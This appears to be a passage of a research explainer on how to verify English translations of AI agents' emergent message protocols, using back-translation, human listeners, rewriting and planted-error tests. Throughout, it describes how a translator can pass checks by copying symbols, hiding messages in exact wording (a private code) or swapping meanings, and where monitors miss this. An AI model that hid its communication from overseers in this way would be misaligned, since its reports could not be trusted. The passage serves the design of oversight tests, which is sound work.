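Neither copying system ever ranked in the bottom two when it translated its own output back, but both always did with X-Check. That probably explains most of the jump in Pearson correlation from −0.30 to 0.98, since two systems far worse than the rest can push it close to 1 by themselves. The rank correlation for the same five systems rose only from −0.15 to 0.55. Without copying systems, X-Check helped with three or four competitors but did slightly worse with five. It seems good at detecting copying systems but less reliable at ranking honest translators.

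X-Check can still fail if all the back-translators let copied words through. In the earlier model of copying, a system doesn't know a share u of the words, and a word it translates comes back unchanged with probability k. Let r be the average probability that the back-translators return a copied word unchanged. A system that copies its unknown words then scores

k(1 − u) + ru = k + (r − k)u,

so copying raises the score whenever r is greater than k. Take k = 0.8 and 20% unknown words. The copying system scores 84 if every back-translator passes copied words through, and 70 if they do so only 30% of the time. A system that knows every word scores 80.

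Back-translators for an agents' protocol could easily have a high r. If each learned English words and the agents' symbols together, as Levy and colleagues' model did, each may have learned to write symbol 35 whenever it reads symbol 35, in which case averaging over ten such models would not help.

X-Check also gives higher scores to translators that agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. Suppose the toy protocol has three pairs of translators, two faithful and one that swaps "red" and "blue". If we leave out round trips within a pair, which a private code can pass, each faithful F scores 100% with the other faithful G and 0% with the false one, for an average of 50%, while the false F averages 0%. But if two of the three pairs make the same swap, each false F averages 50% and the faithful F averages 0%.

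Repeating the round trip with a single model doesn't replace independent back-translators. In *ConsistencyChecker*, Hong, Yu and You (2025) had language models translate English paragraphs into another language and back three times, then compared the result with the original. The scores correlated above 0.7 with an automatic ranking from a 2024 translation competition. Repetition lets small errors build up until they are easy to measure, which helps rank models that learned their languages from human text. But a pair of translators that swaps "red" and "blue" still returns AX after three round trips.

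### Where an independent back-translator could come from

Zhuo and colleagues could use systems that other groups had already trained for German or Czech. An emergent protocol has no ready-made independent translators, and each new training run produces a new protocol, so a researcher would have to make her own. She could teach people the protocol, train a separate model, or use the sender itself. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a round trip that uses any of these methods.

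In an experiment reported in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022), two agents learned to play a game in which a parent searches a grid of 81 squares for a lost child, and the child can send a token to show where it is. The agents settled on nine tokens, each for a different area. People then took the child's role. They saw their own location, chose a token, and watched a replay of where the parent agent went, so they had to work out the tokens' meanings from the agent's behaviour.

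Karten and colleagues recruited 106 people and removed 30 who didn't finish or failed an attention check. The rest played 20 rounds in each role. The screen showed the tokens as points on a map, arranged so that neighbouring points usually stood for neighbouring areas. When a person played the child, the parent took 13.09 steps on average with these tokens and 14.54 with tokens whose map positions were unrelated to their meanings. People can evidently learn something about a small protocol quickly, especially if it has a regular structure.

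The researcher would turn such a person into a back-translator by hiding the child's location and showing F's English instead, for example "near the top left corner". The person would choose a token, and the parent agent would act on it. This would catch private codes and swapped words, because the person learned English long before seeing F's translations. People must learn the tokens from scenes and outcomes, as they did in Karten and colleagues' study, because a person who learns them from F's translations will learn F's code.

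The main drawback is that people may learn the protocol badly. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), 15 pairs of people learned an artificial language and then used it to communicate. They soon replaced the labels they had learned, keeping only parts of them. A frozen listener can't adjust to such changes the way a human partner can. The researcher therefore needs to measure how well each person does without F, by showing them the scene itself and asking for a message. If the listener succeeds 70% of the time with those messages and 40% with messages based on F's English, the English probably causes most of the difference.

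A protocol for photographs is also much larger than nine tokens. In Levy and colleagues' inter-category game, the messages had an entropy of about 7.7 bits, making them as varied as 210 equally common messages. That is a lot to memorise, though it may be possible in a few weeks. People who learn from photographs may also mistake a message about the background for one about the giraffe, as F might, and the round trip would then pass despite the mistake.

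Training a separate model would take fewer resources. If the sender describes every photograph in Levy and colleagues' collection, the researcher gets about 585,000 caption-message pairs. She could train F on half of the photographs and G on the other half, without showing G any of F's output. F and G then couldn't develop a shared code, but they could still learn the same mistakes from the captions.

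Training G on a different kind of caption can reduce this risk. For the giraffe game, she could show people all ten photographs and ask them to describe the target so that someone else could pick it out. They would then have a reason to mention the background or the camera angle.

A general-purpose language model could also learn the protocol from examples. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, language models learned the artificial languages more easily than people did. But when communicating in these languages, the models tended to give the same label to several things. On average, 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for people. If G also reused labels this way, it would merge messages that F had correctly kept apart, making F look worse than it is.

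The sender already knows the protocol perfectly, but it takes pictures as input, not English. An outside image-text model such as CLIP could bridge the gap:

1. F translates a message into English.
2. The image-text model searches a pool of photographs for the one that best fits the English.
3. The frozen sender describes that photograph.
4. The researcher compares the sender's new message with the original, or gives it to the listener with the original candidates.

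No part of this back-translator has learned from F. If F translates AX as "blue circle", the image-text model finds a blue circle, the sender describes it as BX, and the round trip fails as it should.

The pool must not contain the photograph the sender originally saw. Suppose the message means "pale background", F writes "a giraffe eating leaves", and the only photograph of a giraffe eating leaves in the pool is the original. The sender will repeat its original message, and F will pass despite the false translation. Even with other giraffes in the pool, F may pass because giraffes often stand in front of a pale sky. The pool should therefore include giraffes against dark backgrounds and other animals against pale ones.

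This method can also reject a faithful translation, because the image-text model may recognise giraffes more reliably than pale backgrounds. Human descriptions of backgrounds can test for this problem. Researchers can easily measure the baseline by giving the sender randomly chosen photographs. In the inter-category game, an entropy of 7.7 bits means that two random photographs get the same message at least 0.5% of the time.

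### Removing symbols and rewriting the English

A simpler test keeps the original G but deletes the agents' symbols from F's English before G reads it. This catches copying. If F translates AX as "shape AX", only "shape" remains, and G can do no better than guess. The test needs only a list of the symbols, but the list must include other ways of writing them, such as "thirty-five" for symbol 35. The test also misses cases where F replaces the symbols with fixed English substitutes.

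Deleting symbols is more informative than rejecting every text that contains one. If F writes "a man on a court 35 40" and the score hardly falls when "35 40" is deleted, G could recover the message from the English words. A large fall means the English words carried little of the message.

Rewriting the English between the two translators detects codes that depend on exact wording. Suppose F describes every message as a red circle but words each description differently: "red circle" for AX, "a red circle" for AY, "circle, red" for BX and "a circle that is red" for BY. The back-translator G can recover all four messages. If someone rewrites all four texts as "a red circle", G receives the same text every time and gets one message in four right.

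The rewriter must understand English but have no information about F's code, so a language model from another developer would be a reasonable choice. It should not have access to the message or the scene, since it might correct F's mistakes. Like the altered-text tests on activations, rewriting doesn't expose swapped words.

The score can fall after rewriting even if F didn't use a code, because the rewriter may have lost a detail or G may be sensitive to harmless changes of wording. To measure how much rewriting alone lowers the score, the researcher can have G translate human captions before and after rewriting and compare how often the listener succeeds. A larger drop for F's English than for the captions would be evidence of a code.

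### Comparing the English with the scene

All the tests so far need a G, but the researcher knows what the sender saw, so she can also check directly whether the English is true of it. In the toy protocol, this exposes any false description, such as F writing "blue circle" when the sender sees a red circle. Liu and colleagues also added a direct test to their comparison in English, by running the formal assertions about software on real code. With one small language model, the whole procedure raised the share of correct translations among those it returned from 75% to 91.6% on one set of statements, and from 64% to 85% on another.

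Levy and colleagues used CLIP scores to check the English directly against the photographs. These scores correlated only weakly (0.26) with measures comparing the English with human captions, so a translation can do well on one and badly on the other. Neither tests whether the English describes the message or only the photograph.

A better version of the test takes all the scenes for which the sender sends the same message and counts how many of them the English fits. It also counts how many other scenes the English fits. The results for AX in the toy protocol are below.

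| English for AX | Share of AX scenes it fits | Share of other scenes it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "red circle" | 100% | 0% |
| "red" | 100% | 33% |
| "a thing" | 100% | 100% |
| "blue circle" | 0% | 33% |

If a message means "pale background", the sender should also use it for photographs of cows and aeroplanes against pale skies, and "a giraffe eating leaves" would fit few of those. Researchers can test this with little extra work because agents reuse most of their messages. The test fails if the two explanations fit the same photographs, for instance if every pale background has a giraffe in front of it. The researcher would then have to edit a photograph, by darkening the background or replacing the giraffe, and see which change makes the sender choose a different message. These tests are also proposals.

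Human readers can take the listener's place by reading F's English and picking one of the candidates. Andreas and colleagues ran this kind of test, mostly with a statistical model of a human reader. The test requires no knowledge of the protocol, and it catches private codes, copying and swapped words. But a reader who picks the right photograph because the English mentions a giraffe may still be wrong about what the message told the listener. Harder candidates help with this problem, as they do when the agents' listener makes the choice.

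Giving readers a task with a right answer is better than asking them to rate the translation. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, couldn't find raters fluent in both languages, so their raters saw only the translated text and a checklist. The raters agreed with the strongest automatic judge on 75.4% of the items. Depending on the language, between 18% and 43% of the question types required knowledge of the original text, which the raters didn't have. Nobody can read an agent's original message, so anyone rating its translation would lack that knowledge too.

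*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) suggests testing whether a very large number of translations are fluent and consistent with one another, which requires neither readers of the protocol nor scenes. A translator that replaces "turtle" with another word in some contexts may produce a believable paragraph, but it will probably contradict itself eventually. The test works best for connected text, such as a long exchange about the same events. The messages in a referential game describe unrelated images, so they offer few chances for a contradiction. In the toy protocol, a translator that always swaps "red" and "blue" never contradicts itself.

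### Trying the tests on deliberately bad translators

Before trusting any of these tests, a researcher should check that translators known to be bad fail it. The table shows this check for the toy protocol. The scores apply when the four messages are equally common, the independent back-translator knows ordinary English and the protocol, and the human reader knows only English and chooses among all four objects. The first four score columns show exact recovery, and the last shows how often the reader picks the right object.

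| What F does | Its own G | Its own G, symbols removed | Its own G, English rewritten | Independent back-translator | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates faithfully | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies the symbols | 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Hides the message in the wording | 100% | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Uses one of the nine wholly false assignments | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
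| Gives only the colour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The independent back-translator doesn't catch copied symbols, because anyone who knows the protocol can read AX and write AX. Removing the symbols before back-translation solves this. It also helps to compare the score with chance, which is 25% here. An uninformative text scores 25%, but a wholly false assignment scores 0% because it leads an English reader to the wrong message every time. A score of 100% with F's own G and 0% with an independent back-translator is a clear sign that the English carries the message in a private code.

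An average of 50% is harder to interpret. A translator that gives only the colour scores 50%, but so does one that describes two messages correctly and swaps the descriptions of the other two. Scoring each message separately distinguishes them, because the first translator gets each message right about half the time, while the second always gets the same two messages right and the other two wrong.

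The human reader catches every bad translator in this table, but only because each toy message describes the whole object. With photographs, the other tests are still necessary.

Making bad translators for a real protocol doesn't require any new training. The researcher can change the output of the F she already has:

- To imitate copying, she adds the message's symbols to the end of each translation.
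- To imitate relabelling, she exchanges pairs of words, such as "left" and "right" or "man" and "woman".
- To imitate lost detail, she keeps only the main noun of each sentence.

If a program changes the relabelled English back to the original words before F's own G reads it, the score stays exactly the same, as the relabelling proof requires. The researcher should give the relabelled English to an independent back-translator without that correction, and the score should fall. If it doesn't, the test can't detect that kind of error. She also needs a translator that ought to pass, which requires a designed protocol whose meanings she knows.

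Haznitrama and Oh show why automatic judges need the same kind of testing. They wanted a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about translated conversations, and tested three candidates by removing the evidence that a question depended on, rewording questions without changing their meaning, reversing questions so that the right answer changed from yes to no, and planting single errors in translations. All three models detected missing evidence and changed only 2% to 3% of their answers after a rewording. But when the questions were reversed, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by only 6.1 points.

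A judge like DeepSeek's would be useless for checking whether F's English fits a photograph, because it might approve almost anything. The planted errors also show how often a judge misses a mistake. The three judges missed between 10% and 19% of them. A researcher can measure her own test's miss rate by planting errors in a few hundred translations and counting how many the test misses.

A planted error can sometimes reveal a real one. If swapping "left" and "right" in F's English raises the score with an independent back-translator, F probably had the two words reversed.
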